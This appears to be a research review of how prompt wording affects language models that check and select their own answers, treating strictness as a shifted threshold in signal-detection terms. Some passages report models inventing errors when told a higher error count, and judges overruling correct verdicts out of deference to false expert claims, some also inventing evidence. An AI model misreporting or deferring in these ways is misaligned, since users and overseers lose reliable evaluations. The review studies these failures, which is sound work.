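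One experiment tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with five prompts. The baseline prompt told the model to use the evidence to decide whether the claim was supported. A permissive prompt added that the model should not reject a claim only because evidence was missing. A strict prompt told it to accept a claim only if the evidence explicitly supported every part. The other two prompts had the model break the claim into parts before applying the permissive or the strict rule.

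The five prompts placed Gemini at five points along one ROC curve, with the baseline between the permissive and the strict prompts. Breaking the claim into parts strengthened the effect of both the permissive and the strict rules. The strict prompts made Gemini reject more of the hard false claims but also more true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the baseline prompt lay on the same curve, and the strict prompts moved Gemini towards Claude's point.

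The two models' published rates with the baseline prompt can be used to check this result. In the table, a rejected true claim counts as a false rejection. A negative leniency means the threshold is above the midpoint, so the model is strict.

| Evidence | Model | True claims rejected | Hard false claims accepted | *d*′ | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 13.9% | 26.1% | 1.7 | 0.2 |
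| Clinical trials | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.3% | 13.8% | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Tables | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 13.0% | 26.0% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Tables | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 10.5% | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| Charts | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 24.4% | 39.4% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Charts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.4% | 16.9% | 1.0 | −0.4 |

On all three kinds of evidence, the models are about equally good at telling true claims from false ones, and Claude is stricter.

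Neither model wrote the claims it judged, so Liu, Rao and colleagues added a small test of self-verification. GPT-4o-mini answered 200 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 198 from the hardest part of GPQA. It then judged its own answers with a permissive, baseline or strict prompt. GPT-5-mini decided whether each verdict was right and whether each rejection identified the real error.

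The strict prompt scored best on both of the paper's measures, which reward rejections for the right reason. The paper also reports high false positive counts for this prompt, 101 on AIME and 94 on GPQA. It interprets these as rejections of correct answers, but by its own definitions they also include wrong answers that the model rejected for an invalid reason. Subtracting those wrong answers leaves far fewer rejections of correct ones.

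| Questions | Prompt | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | *t*/*f* | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Permissive | 5 of 27 (19%) | 67 of 173 (39%) | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| AIME | Baseline | 6 of 27 (22%) | 56 of 173 (32%) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| AIME | Strict | 8 of 27 (30%) | 42 of 173 (24%) | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GPQA | Permissive | 27 of 69 (39%) | 61 of 129 (47%) | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| GPQA | Baseline | 26 of 69 (38%) | 54 of 129 (42%) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
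| GPQA | Strict | 30 of 69 (43%) | 41 of 129 (32%) | 1.8 | 0.6 |

On AIME, the model rejected two more correct answers and 14 more wrong ones with the strict prompt than with the baseline. On GPQA, it rejected four more correct answers and 13 more wrong ones. These results balance those for Llama-3, because here the prompt that increased false rejections also made acceptance a better sign of a correct answer.

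Discrimination didn't change on AIME. It rose on GPQA, but the numbers are so small that chance could explain the rise. GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak model that got most of these problems wrong, so there were many more wrong answers to catch than correct answers to reject by mistake.

With the strict prompt, the model rejected 131 wrong AIME answers but identified the real error in only 38 of them. That would matter a great deal if the model then had to repair the answers, but a system that only discards rejected candidates doesn't use the model's reasons for rejecting them.

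### Telling the checker what to look for

Some changes of wording do help models tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took explanations of moral judgments about images and introduced errors into some of them by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. They then asked models whether each explanation contained an error. The wording of the check had a large effect on how often the models caught missing steps, but little effect on how often they caught contradictions and invented details.

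| Prompt | Clean explanations flagged | Missing steps caught | *d*′ | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic question about errors | 20% | 31% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Based on a list of error types | 20% | 79% | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Aimed at missing steps | 50% | 90% | 1.3 | −0.6 |

The prompt with the list of error types caught many more missing steps without flagging any more of the clean explanations. The prompt aimed at missing steps caught another 11% but flagged half of the clean explanations, and *d*′ was slightly lower, so it mostly made the models stricter. Although both prompts drew attention to omissions, describing the possible errors seems to have helped the models recognise one, while asking for a particular error seems to have led them to report it in explanations that didn't contain it.

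The exact rates warrant some caution. In the paper's main comparison, six models caught between 30% and 68% of the missing steps. Park and colleagues say this comparison used the prompt based on error types, yet the 79% rate is above that range. The models were also checking altered explanations of moral judgments, where it can be debatable whether a step is necessary.

An instruction about how to check can also improve discrimination. When Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason before giving its verdict in Game of 24, false rejections and false acceptances both fell. Such a prompt changes how the model checks, so the ROC curve need not stay the same.

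### Saying that there are errors

The fault-seeking prompts so far combine an instruction to look for errors with a hint that there are some. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) comes close to testing the hint alone. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google looked for grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English. The neutral prompt asked if the text had any errors and told the model to list them if so. Another prompt stated that the text contained errors and told the model to find them all.

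The statement had little effect. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reliably reported more errors, by 0.6 per passage on average. The average for GPT-4o rose by 0.9, but its results varied too much to rule out chance, and the other three models hardly changed. GPT-5.4 already listed about seven errors too many per passage with the neutral prompt, so the statement explains little of its over-reporting.

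Stating a *number* of errors had a much larger effect. Yang told the models that a passage contained either two more errors than it did or two fewer. Given the higher number, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors than when given the lower one, while the two Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when asked neutrally. When told there were six, it listed the same error and made up five more, including four misplaced spaces.

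The number of errors stated in the prompt also affected how reliable the listed errors were. Yang scored the lists against an annotator's corrections, using a measure that gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to finding every error. All six models scored highest when the prompt understated the number of errors. They probably listed only the errors they were surest of, as a checker does when it needs stronger evidence to report a fault.

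Every passage in this experiment contained at least three errors, so the experiment can't show whether telling a model that errors exist makes it reject flawless text. It may also understate the effect, because the statement adds no information when the model has already found several errors, whereas for a correct answer it would be new and false. Repeating the comparison on passages with no errors would settle this.

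Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether false claims about correct work change a judge's verdict. The judges were models that evaluated tasks completed by an AI agent and could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge evaluated a task three times, then again with a note claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. A remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work still reversed about one in ten.

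In one case, the agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work. When it was also given the false note, it confirmed the same facts but wrote that it deferred to the expert and failed the work.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues then varied the note for Sonnet 4.6 and counted how many more types of error the judge reported. Asserting that the errors were present had a much larger effect than telling the judge to check for them. The effect was largest when the note cited a domain expert and smallest when it cited another language model. It also shrank steadily as the wording went from "definitely" to "might". A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. The agent had failed the tasks in this part of the study, so some of the extra errors the judge reported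 may have been real.

On four of the five sets of tasks, a judge was more likely to fail correct work after a false claim of failure than to pass faulty work after a false claim of success. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where the agent's own passing tests may have made false claims of failure less convincing. When models are given no claim about whether the work succeeded, they tend instead to accept too much.

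### The prompt as evidence about the answer

The question "What's the problem with the response below?" presupposes that the response has a problem. Even a direct answer, such as "the problem is the arithmetic", accepts this, so the model has to reject the question to say that there is no problem. "Does the response have a problem?" leaves both answers open, while "Verify that the response below is correct" suggests that the response is correct.

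In ordinary writing, people who ask what is wrong with an answer usually have a reason to think that something is. A model that has learned from such writing may therefore treat the question itself as evidence. An ideal reasoner would add it to the other evidence:

log odds that the answer is correct = log odds beforehand + evidence from the answer + evidence from the prompt

If the prompt is the same for every candidate, the last term is too. It raises or lowers the model's confidence in all the candidates equally, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. This would explain why asking the model to look for faults greatly changed its leniency but had little effect on its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

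The size of the shift could also be reasonable. In the signal-detection model, an ideal reasoner moves its threshold by *B*/*d*′ when the log odds of a mistake change by *B*. Llama-3's threshold on MMLU moved by 1.6, and its *d*′ was between 0.6 and 1.0, so *B* is between 1.0 and 1.6. The model behaved as though the odds of a mistake were three to five times as high with the fault-seeking prompt as with the confirming one. A person might make a similar adjustment when a colleague asks a pointed question.

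When a program sends the same prompt with every candidate, the wording carries no information about any of them, so it is a mistake to infer from it whether a candidate is correct. But a model that sees one candidate at a time cannot detect that the wording is always the same unless the prompt includes that information.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues' results fit this account well. Claims influenced the judge more than instructions did, and claims from confident experts influenced it most, which is how a sensible reader would treat testimony. A strict standard of proof, such as the one in Liu, Rao and colleagues' experiment, sets how much support an answer needs without hinting at whether the answer has it. Both kinds of wording can cause false rejections, but only a hint that the answer is wrong gives the model a false reason to doubt it.

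### Evidence or deference?

Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's apparent opinion, is another common cause of rejected answers. For example, a model may withdraw a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" A prompt that presupposes a fault could work in the same way, because the model may infer that the user expects a fault and so supply one. Alternatively, the prompt may actually make the model less confident in the answer.

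Switching from the confirming prompt to the fault-seeking prompt lowered Llama-3's acceptance of wrong answers proportionally more than its acceptance of correct ones. Acceptance of correct and wrong answers fell by 17% and 35% respectively on MMLU, 24% and 37% on GSM8K, and 12% and 32% on CommonsenseQA. The quality of the answer therefore still mattered. If the model had given in to the prompt a fixed fraction of the time, regardless of the answer, both rates would have fallen by the same proportion. But it may have given in more readily when it was unsure, which would also produce the larger fall for wrong answers.

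The judges' written reasoning looks more like deference. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues had other models compare each reversed verdict with the judge's earlier evaluation of the same work. In 67% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, the judge had investigated about as thoroughly as before, reached the correct conclusion again and then overruled itself. The two smaller open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. But someone who trusts a specialist over their own inspection would also overrule a correct conclusion, so the reasoning alone can't establish that the judges were deferring.

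Changing who makes the claim would be a better test. A user who admits to knowing nothing about the subject should influence the model less than a reliable stranger if the model treats the claim as evidence, but more if it is trying to please the user. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues varied the source's expertise, but not whether the source was the user. They found that the note had about half as much effect among the agent's own messages as in the instructions or a user's message. This suggests that the speaker's role matters as well as the claim, though a judge might also have good reason to trust its instructions more than the agent's messages.

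Another test would be to tell the model that a coin toss had decided between the fault-seeking and the confirming wording. A model that treats the wording as evidence should then ignore the difference, while one that complies with the request might still look for a fault. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tried something similar when they warned Sonnet 4.6 that earlier reviews might be unreliable or adversarial. The false note then reversed 5% of its correct verdicts, compared with 18% without the warning. However, the warning also told the model not to defer to a stated verdict, so it would have reduced the note's influence whether the model was treating it as evidence or complying with it.

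A third test is to compare the effect of fault-seeking words placed before the answer with their effect when placed after it. A language model processes text in order, so words after an answer can't change the activations it computed while reading that answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma had largely evaluated an answer before it reached the instruction to check it. If fault-seeking words have the same effect in both positions, they probably change how the model uses its evaluation, by moving the threshold or by making the model defer. If they have more effect before the answer, they may change the evaluation itself.

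## When does the wording change which candidate is chosen?

When a scheme returns the highest-scoring candidate, taking two points off every score doesn't change the answer, as the egg example showed. Neither does halving every score, or any other change that keeps the candidates in the same order.

A harsher prompt can cause many false rejections without changing which candidate ranks first. It can change the choice if it lowers some candidates' scores more than others', or if the scores are so coarse that candidates tie.

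### Ties and weighted votes

A yes-or-no verdict is the coarsest score. In the egg example, B, C and E all get a yes, and a random choice among them returns $18 two times in three. Subtracting two points from every score turns B's yes into a no, and the model then always returns $18. The equal shift affects the choice because it changes which candidates tie for first place. If a shift turns every verdict into a no, the choice depends on the fallback rule.

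Candidates also tie on finer scales. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models rate their own programs from 1 to 10. For one problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave the top mark to 12 of its 16 candidates, although only four of the 16 were correct. A random choice among those 12 would be right at most a third of the time. The model returned a program that passed the examples in the question but was too slow for large inputs.

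Asking for more verdicts doesn't always break ties between candidates. In one experiment in *OpenDeepThink* (2026), a model gave eight verdicts on every candidate, but the reported accuracy of 41% is still an average over random choices among candidates with equal scores.

A stricter prompt might help when most candidates get the top mark, because lowering their scores can reveal differences between them. If the prompt is too strict, the candidates will tie at the bottom of the scale instead.

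In a weighted vote, an equal shift can change the winner even when no candidates tie. Suppose a checker gives one correct candidate a 95% probability of being right and gives two candidates with the same wrong answer 50% each. If the scheme adds the probabilities for each answer, the wrong answer wins by 1.00 to 0.95. Now suppose a stricter prompt divides every candidate's odds by four. The probabilities fall to 83% and 20%, and the correct answer wins by 0.83 to 0.40. Adding the odds instead would avoid this, since dividing them all by four leaves the totals in the same proportion.

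### Longer solutions give a checker more to doubt

Suppose a checker goes through a solution step by step, rejects it if any step looks wrong, and wrongly flags each correct step with probability 0.02, independently of the others. A correct solution with *n* steps then passes with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.82 for 10 steps and 0.55 for 30. If a candidate's score is the share of repeated checks it passes, a short correct solution will usually rank above a long one.

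This bias does no harm if both solutions are correct, but the short one may be wrong. Suppose it has nine correct steps and one error, which the checker misses with probability *m*. The short solution then passes with probability *m* × 0.98⁹, or about 0.83*m*, so it scores higher than the correct 30-step solution if *m* is above 0.65.

A fault-seeking prompt should make the checker both miss fewer real errors and flag more correct steps. The table uses invented rates to compare the checker's results under a confirming prompt with two possible results under a fault-seeking one.

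| Prompt | Correct steps flagged | Real errors missed | Long correct solution passes | Short wrong solution passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | 0.2% | 90% | 94.2% | 88.4% |
| Fault-seeking, catches some errors | 2% | 70% | 54.5% | 58.4% |
| Fault-seeking, catches more errors | 2% | 50% | 54.5% | 41.7% |

In the middle row, the checker catches three times as many real errors as it does with the confirming prompt, but it ranks the wrong solution first. It has to catch about half of the errors before the correct solution clearly ranks first again.

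With only one check per solution, the effect is much smaller. If the model breaks ties at random, it returns the correct solution 52.9% of the time in the top row, 48.1% in the middle and 56.4% in the bottom. As the number of checks grows, the model becomes almost certain to return whichever solution passes more often.

The size of this bias depends on the assumptions, and false alarms are often not independent. If a checker misunderstands the question, it may object to every solution, however short. A long solution may also explain each step more fully, making the steps easier to check. Many prompts ask for a verdict on the whole solution, so one doubtful step need not lead to a rejection. Naik and colleagues' strict step-by-step prompt did make models reject more correct proofs, but that result doesn't show whether the increase was largest for long proofs.

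Scoring a solution by the share of its steps that the checker flags would remove the advantage of being short, but a single fatal error would then count for less in a long solution than in a short one.

### The probability of "True"

Many ties disappear if the score is a probability instead of a verdict. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a score of this kind called P(True). The model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that it is true. In a common version, the prompt ends just before the verdict, and a program reads the probabilities that the model gives to "True" and "False" as the next word:

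score = p(True) / (p(True) + p(False))

An answer with a score of 0.9 ranks above one with 0.7, although the model would most likely call both true. If a new wording changes the log odds of "True" by the same amount for every candidate, their order stays the same.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested how well this score separates correct answers from wrong ones. Five small open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers difficult science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each model chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token and then judged whether that choice was correct. A second version of the judging prompt differed only in its opening sentence, which presented the task as an audit of the answer.

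The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. The score in the "option" columns is the length-adjusted probability that the model had assigned to its chosen option.

| Model | ARC: option | ARC: "True" | ARC: "True", audit | TruthfulQA: option | TruthfulQA: "True" | TruthfulQA: "True", audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
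| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

On ARC-Challenge, asking for a verdict helped the two Qwen models and Phi-2 a great deal. On TruthfulQA, it clearly helped only Qwen2.5-7B, and TinyLlama tended to score its wrong answers higher than its correct ones. Even for Qwen2.5-7B, the option's total probability, unadjusted for length, did better on TruthfulQA, with an area of 0.74. Total probability needs no second prompt, but the comparison isn't exact because Phalod tested this score on the options with the highest total probability.

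The audit wording made little difference on ARC-Challenge. On TruthfulQA, it raised the area for Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.55 to 0.62, so it must have changed some answers' scores more than others'. TinyLlama's results on ARC-Challenge look more like an equal shift in all answers' scores, because the audit wording reduced the average gap between its scores and its accuracy from 0.54 to 0.50 but left the area at 0.525. That area is close to chance, though, so an unequal shift might also have left it unchanged.

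These results don't directly show how well the score would choose among candidates. Phalod scored one answer per question, so the area measures whether a correct answer to one question outscores a wrong answer to another, whereas selection compares answers to the same question. If a prompt lowered all scores on hard questions equally and none on easy ones, the area would change but the model would make the same choices.

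### One at a time, in pairs or in a list

A checker can also see several candidates at once. *Mid-Harness* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements and counts the model calls each needs. For eight candidates, scoring each separately takes eight calls, comparing every pair takes 28, and choosing from a list takes one.

When a language model compares two candidates in one prompt, wording that lowers both candidates' strengths by the same amount does not change either one's chance of being chosen. This follows from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of paired comparisons, in which that chance depends only on the difference between the two strengths.

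But ranking separate scores also cancels a shift that is equal for all candidates, so if comparing candidates in one prompt helps, it must help in some other way. The model's standard may vary from call to call, so that it judges one candidate strictly and the next leniently, whereas it probably applies the same standard to two candidates in the same prompt. Including a rival candidate may also help the model detect a mistake it would otherwise miss.

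*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of the latter. A competition problem asked for the smallest possible value of a product of three positive numbers. The correct answer is 1/576, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B answered 576 in 67 of its 128 solutions and 1/576 in 45. In the wrong solutions, the model assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1.

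When the model scored one of those wrong solutions separately from the others, it gave it 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 trials. When it scored the same solution in random groups of four, it gave it 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 trials. In one of these groups, three solutions had the answer 576 and one had 1/576. The model identified the disagreement, checked whether the numbers could be less than 1 and found the unjustified assumption. It then scored the three wrong solutions 1 and the correct one 10.

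The correct solution kept the top score, so a shifted threshold can't explain this result. The comparison also depends on which candidates are in the group. About a quarter of random groups would contain no correct solution alongside the wrong one, which might explain the three cases where the score stayed higher.

Kadavath and colleagues had already found that P(True) works better when the model sees many of its own samples before judging one of them.

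Comparing answers in pairs also worked better than rating them separately in larger experiments, though the advantage depends on how many checks each method gets. When Singh and colleagues had models rate answers in pairs instead of separately, on the same 1–10 scale, accuracy on the CodeContests programming problems rose from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Paired rating used up to three times as many checks. When both methods had a total of 64 calls for writing and checking answers, Qwen3-4B-Instruct still averaged about 45% on programming problems with paired ratings and 33% with separate ones.

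*OpenDeepThink* reports that a model judged 86% of 500 pairs of solutions correctly when it saw both solutions together, compared with 59% when it judged them separately. The paper attributes the difference to the separate judgments accepting too many wrong solutions.

Buvanesh and colleagues compared scoring candidates separately, in pairs and in groups of four. They gave each method the same budget in dollars and let the model score each candidate repeatedly. On competition mathematics and puzzles, the best accuracy from scoring in groups of four was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than the best from separate or paired scoring. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, all three methods reached about the same accuracy. At least on the programming problems, repeating separate scores seems to provide some of the benefit of comparison.

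Comparing more candidates at once can make selection worse. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B ranked wrong programs above correct ones more consistently in groups of eight than in smaller groups. Buvanesh and colleagues suggest that comparing many candidates in one prompt is harder. Chen and colleagues' method was also less accurate with longer lists.

When candidates share a prompt, their order can also affect which one is chosen. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested five verifiers on questions about videos and found that weak verifiers often relied on an answer's position instead of the video. Chen and colleagues found that shuffling the candidates had almost no effect, but their prompt asked for the most consistent answer rather than the correct one.

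If a model gives the candidate in one position a fixed advantage, judging each pair in both orders cancels that advantage. For eight candidates, this takes 56 calls instead of 28. Shuffling a list of candidates between repeated calls also cancels the advantage on average.

*Selecting or Solving?* also warns that a verifier can beat a majority vote by solving the question better than the model that wrote the candidates, without being good at selection. The weakest of its five verifiers gained the most from seeing the candidates. When a model judges its own answers, solving the question again could similarly be mistaken for good selection, because the candidates may serve as hints.

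Comparing solutions side by side doesn't stop the checker from penalizing some more than others. In the step-by-step example, the checker still has more places to find an imaginary fault in the 30-step solution than in the 10-step one. Asking which solution has fewer errors might strengthen this bias, while asking which final answer is correct might weaken it.

### Changing only the prompt

The wording experiments in the previous section measured verdicts or rewritten answers, so we can only infer how wording affects selection. Fault-seeking wording greatly changed how many answers Llama-3 kept but hardly changed how well it separated correct answers from wrong ones. If the same is true of scores, a fault-seeking prompt should rank candidates about as well on average as a prompt without that wording.

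A change in wording could change the choice even if the area under the ROC curve stays the same. Suppose that one prompt ranks the egg candidates B, A, C, E, D and another ranks them C, B, E, D, A. Each ranks the correct candidate higher in three of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate, so the area is 0.5 for both. The model returns the top-ranked candidate, which is $26 with the first prompt and $18 with the second.

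Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, found a similar pattern in real scores. They drew 100 candidates for each of 500 MATH questions and kept them fixed while changing the verification prompt. The candidates came from two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, before and after training to follow instructions, and each version judged its own. The score compared the probabilities of a tick and a cross as the next token. Some prompts put meaningless filler before the verdict, either a row of dots or a countdown, such as from 50 to 1.

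For the version without instruction training, the filler changed the accuracy of the top-scoring candidate by about 9 percentage points, and countdowns worked best. For the instruction-trained version, the change was about 3 points. Yet the area under the ROC curve for each question did not differ significantly between prompts. Cheng and colleagues don't make clear whether these differences were measured on all 500 questions or only the harder ones.

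The filler hardly affected weighted votes. Across all the prompts Cheng and colleagues tried, accuracy stayed between 75.0% and 75.8% for one version of the model and between 87.0% and 87.8% for the other. A weighted vote adds up many scores, so a change at the top of the ranking has little effect on the result.

This is direct evidence that changing the verification prompt can affect selection, but none of the changes concerned looking for faults. Cheng and colleagues report accuracy rather than which candidate each prompt returned, and two prompts with the same accuracy could choose different candidates on many questions.

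*When to Rethink* (2026) tested five yes-or-no checking prompts on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts images and text. The best prompt differed between three sets of questions. However, the model checked one initial answer per question rather than choosing among several, and a prompt may do well on one set simply because its strictness suits the share of wrong answers there.

No published experiment seems to hold the candidates fixed, replace a neutral prompt with a fault-seeking one, and report which candidate the model returns each time. One could easily be in an appendix, since Cheng and colleagues describe most of their prompt comparisons in one. Such an experiment would also need to run the neutral prompt twice, because Buvanesh and colleagues found that a model's ranking of the same candidates varies between runs of the same prompt. Some choices would therefore change even if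 the wording had no effect.

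## How many correct answers does a model produce but fail to pick?

*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain) reports a test in which GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, wrote eight answers to each of 86 AIME problems and then chose among them. At least one of the eight was correct on 47 problems (a coverage of 54.7%), and the model picked a correct answer on 36 (a selected accuracy of 41.9%). On the other 11, almost a quarter of the 47, it had written a correct answer but failed to pick it.

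To judge how well the model chose, one also needs to know how often a random candidate would have been right. Jain reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of its headroom, which is the distance from single-sample accuracy to coverage:

share recovered = (selected accuracy − single-sample accuracy) / (coverage − single-sample accuracy)

Single-sample accuracy works out to about 35%, or 30 problems. Choosing among its samples therefore let the model solve about six more problems, out of a possible 17. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43% of its possible gain.

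Coverage can overstate what a model knows, because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer. Guesses rarely succeed on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On a multiple-choice test with four options, however, eight random guesses would include the correct answer 90% of the time, but a model that knew nothing could not identify it.

Jain also had one model choose among another's answers. A stronger verifier from a different family raised selected accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. With 86 problems, those are net changes of three problems and two. Even if no other problems changed, three changes would all go the same way by chance one time in four, and two would half the time. Jain concludes that an outside verifier helps only if it is at least as capable as the model that wrote the answers. That is plausible, but these differences are too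 small to establish it.

Jain also concludes that the problem gets worse as models improve, because the stronger of the two models missed more in percentage points. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the result could be different if measured as a share of headroom. For example, a model that has 20 points of headroom and recovers 36% of it misses 12.8 points, while a better model that has 30 points and recovers 43% misses 17.1. Separate work gives some support to the idea that choosing lags behind answering. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that improving a model's answers during training did not bring a corresponding improvement in its checking, even on the same task.

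### Two gaps with the same name

GPT-5.4-mini's selected accuracy is 12.8 points below its coverage, a shortfall that Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the generation-verification gap. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for the improvement a model gets by filtering or reweighting its answers according to its own verdicts. The closest figure for GPT-5.4-mini is selected accuracy minus single-sample accuracy, about 7 points. If the model became better at choosing, the shortfall would shrink and the improvement would grow.

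This makes claims about scale easy to misread. *Mind the Gap* reports that the relative gap grows steadily with pre-training compute when the verification method is suitable. Jain also reports a gap that grows with ability, but that result is discouraging for self-verification, while the first is encouraging. They can both be true, because a stronger model may gain more from choosing while its coverage rises even faster.

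A model can benefit from choosing among its samples without checking them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a positive gap as the selected answer being right more often than a single sample, and measures it with a majority vote. The shortfall depends on both the model and the method used to choose. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 reward models and language-model judges, and the success rates of individual verifiers differed by as much as 37.5 points.

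An early study found almost no benefit from having a model choose among its own answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, sampled several answers to each question, showed them to the same model as a numbered list, and asked for the number of the best one. The models included Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, and the tasks covered word problems, trivia, common misconceptions and following instructions. In 54 of 56 experiments, the chosen answer did not score significantly better than a random one from the list. Changing the prompt or scoring each answer separately made little difference.

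The two exceptions were both on TriviaQA, which has almost 18,000 questions, so even a small difference is statistically significant. Two significant results in 56 tests is no more than would be expected by chance if choosing never helped. But the strongest models did slightly better by choosing on nearly every task, which suggests a small real benefit.

The benefit can be small even when a model chooses well, because the choice can't affect the score if the candidates are all correct or all wrong. In an example illustrating Jiang and colleagues' method, three of the four candidates are "Utah", "Utah (State)" and "State of Utah". They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to get varied answers, but there was little to gain where the answers still agreed. Comparing the benefit with the headroom, as Jain does, avoids this problem.

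### Why 80% judging accuracy can be worthless

Another measure compares how accurately a model judges answers with how accurately it produces them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) defines one version, for a model that checks its own answers, as the share of its verdicts that are right minus the share of its answers that are right.

If 80% of a model's answers are wrong, a check that rejects every answer is right 80% of the time. Judging accuracy is then 60 points higher than the model's answering accuracy of 20%, but the check can't help the model choose because it treats every candidate alike.

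A check with the same judging accuracy can also be useful. If 20 out of 100 answers are correct, a check that accepts as many wrong answers as correct ones gets exactly 80 verdicts right. If it accepts any answers, half of them are correct, and unlimited resampling would raise accuracy from 20% to 50%. The table shows how much of that improvement eight attempts would bring, if every question is equally hard and the model keeps its last attempt when none passes.

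| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judging accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy after 8 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 80% | 54% | 27% | 50% |
| 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 80% | 80% | 48% | 50% |

For answers that a user supplies, Davidson and colleagues take a check's score and subtract what it would get by always giving the more likely verdict. This leaves zero in all three rows, which is a fair score for the first check but not for the other two. Balanced accuracy, which Davidson and colleagues use for their experiments, distinguishes the checks because it gives correct and wrong answers equal weight.

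*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment on real samples from a one-billion-parameter model answering GSM8K questions, 20.9% of which were correct. The experiment flipped some of a perfect check's verdicts. With 30% flipped, the check was right 70% of the time, and using it to choose among 32 samples gave an accuracy of 28.7%. A check that rejected every sample would have been right 79% of the time but would not have improved accuracy.

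### Facts that a model recognises but can't produce

Davidson and colleagues' experiments show that the difference between judging and answering can appear and disappear during training. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of them. Throughout training, they asked each model to state each fact, confirm the right answer, and reject a wrong one.

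Every model learned to verify the facts before it could state them. The gap between the two abilities then closed as both approached their maximum, except in the smallest Phi-4 model, where it never closed. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the original ones collapsed while their ability to verify them declined more slowly, so the gap reopened. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real facts from 2002 to 2024. They could neither state nor verify the most obscure facts, such as old lottery numbers. They could verify some facts that they couldn't state, and could do both for recent, widely reported ones, such as stock index closing prices.

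A gap of this kind helps with selection only if the model sometimes produces the right answer. Early in training, a model could verify facts well above chance while its accuracy in stating them was near zero, so its samples would rarely include a correct answer to choose.

When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version and continued training, the models stated only the new answer but accepted both as correct. Having these models check their own answers wouldn't separate the current answer from the outdated one, but this might do little harm because they have almost stopped writing the outdated one.

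### When the most common answer is wrong

A majority vote can recover some of the headroom without any check. In the GSM8K experiment with flipped verdicts, coverage was 77.2%, and a majority vote over the 32 samples scored 45.5%, more than twice the accuracy of a single sample. The check did much worse than the vote when 30% of its verdicts were flipped, but better, at 53.1%, when 10% were flipped. It is therefore useful to compare a self-check with the vote as well as with a random candidate. Jain reports that voting did not solve the selection problem on AIME because the models' answers were too varied.

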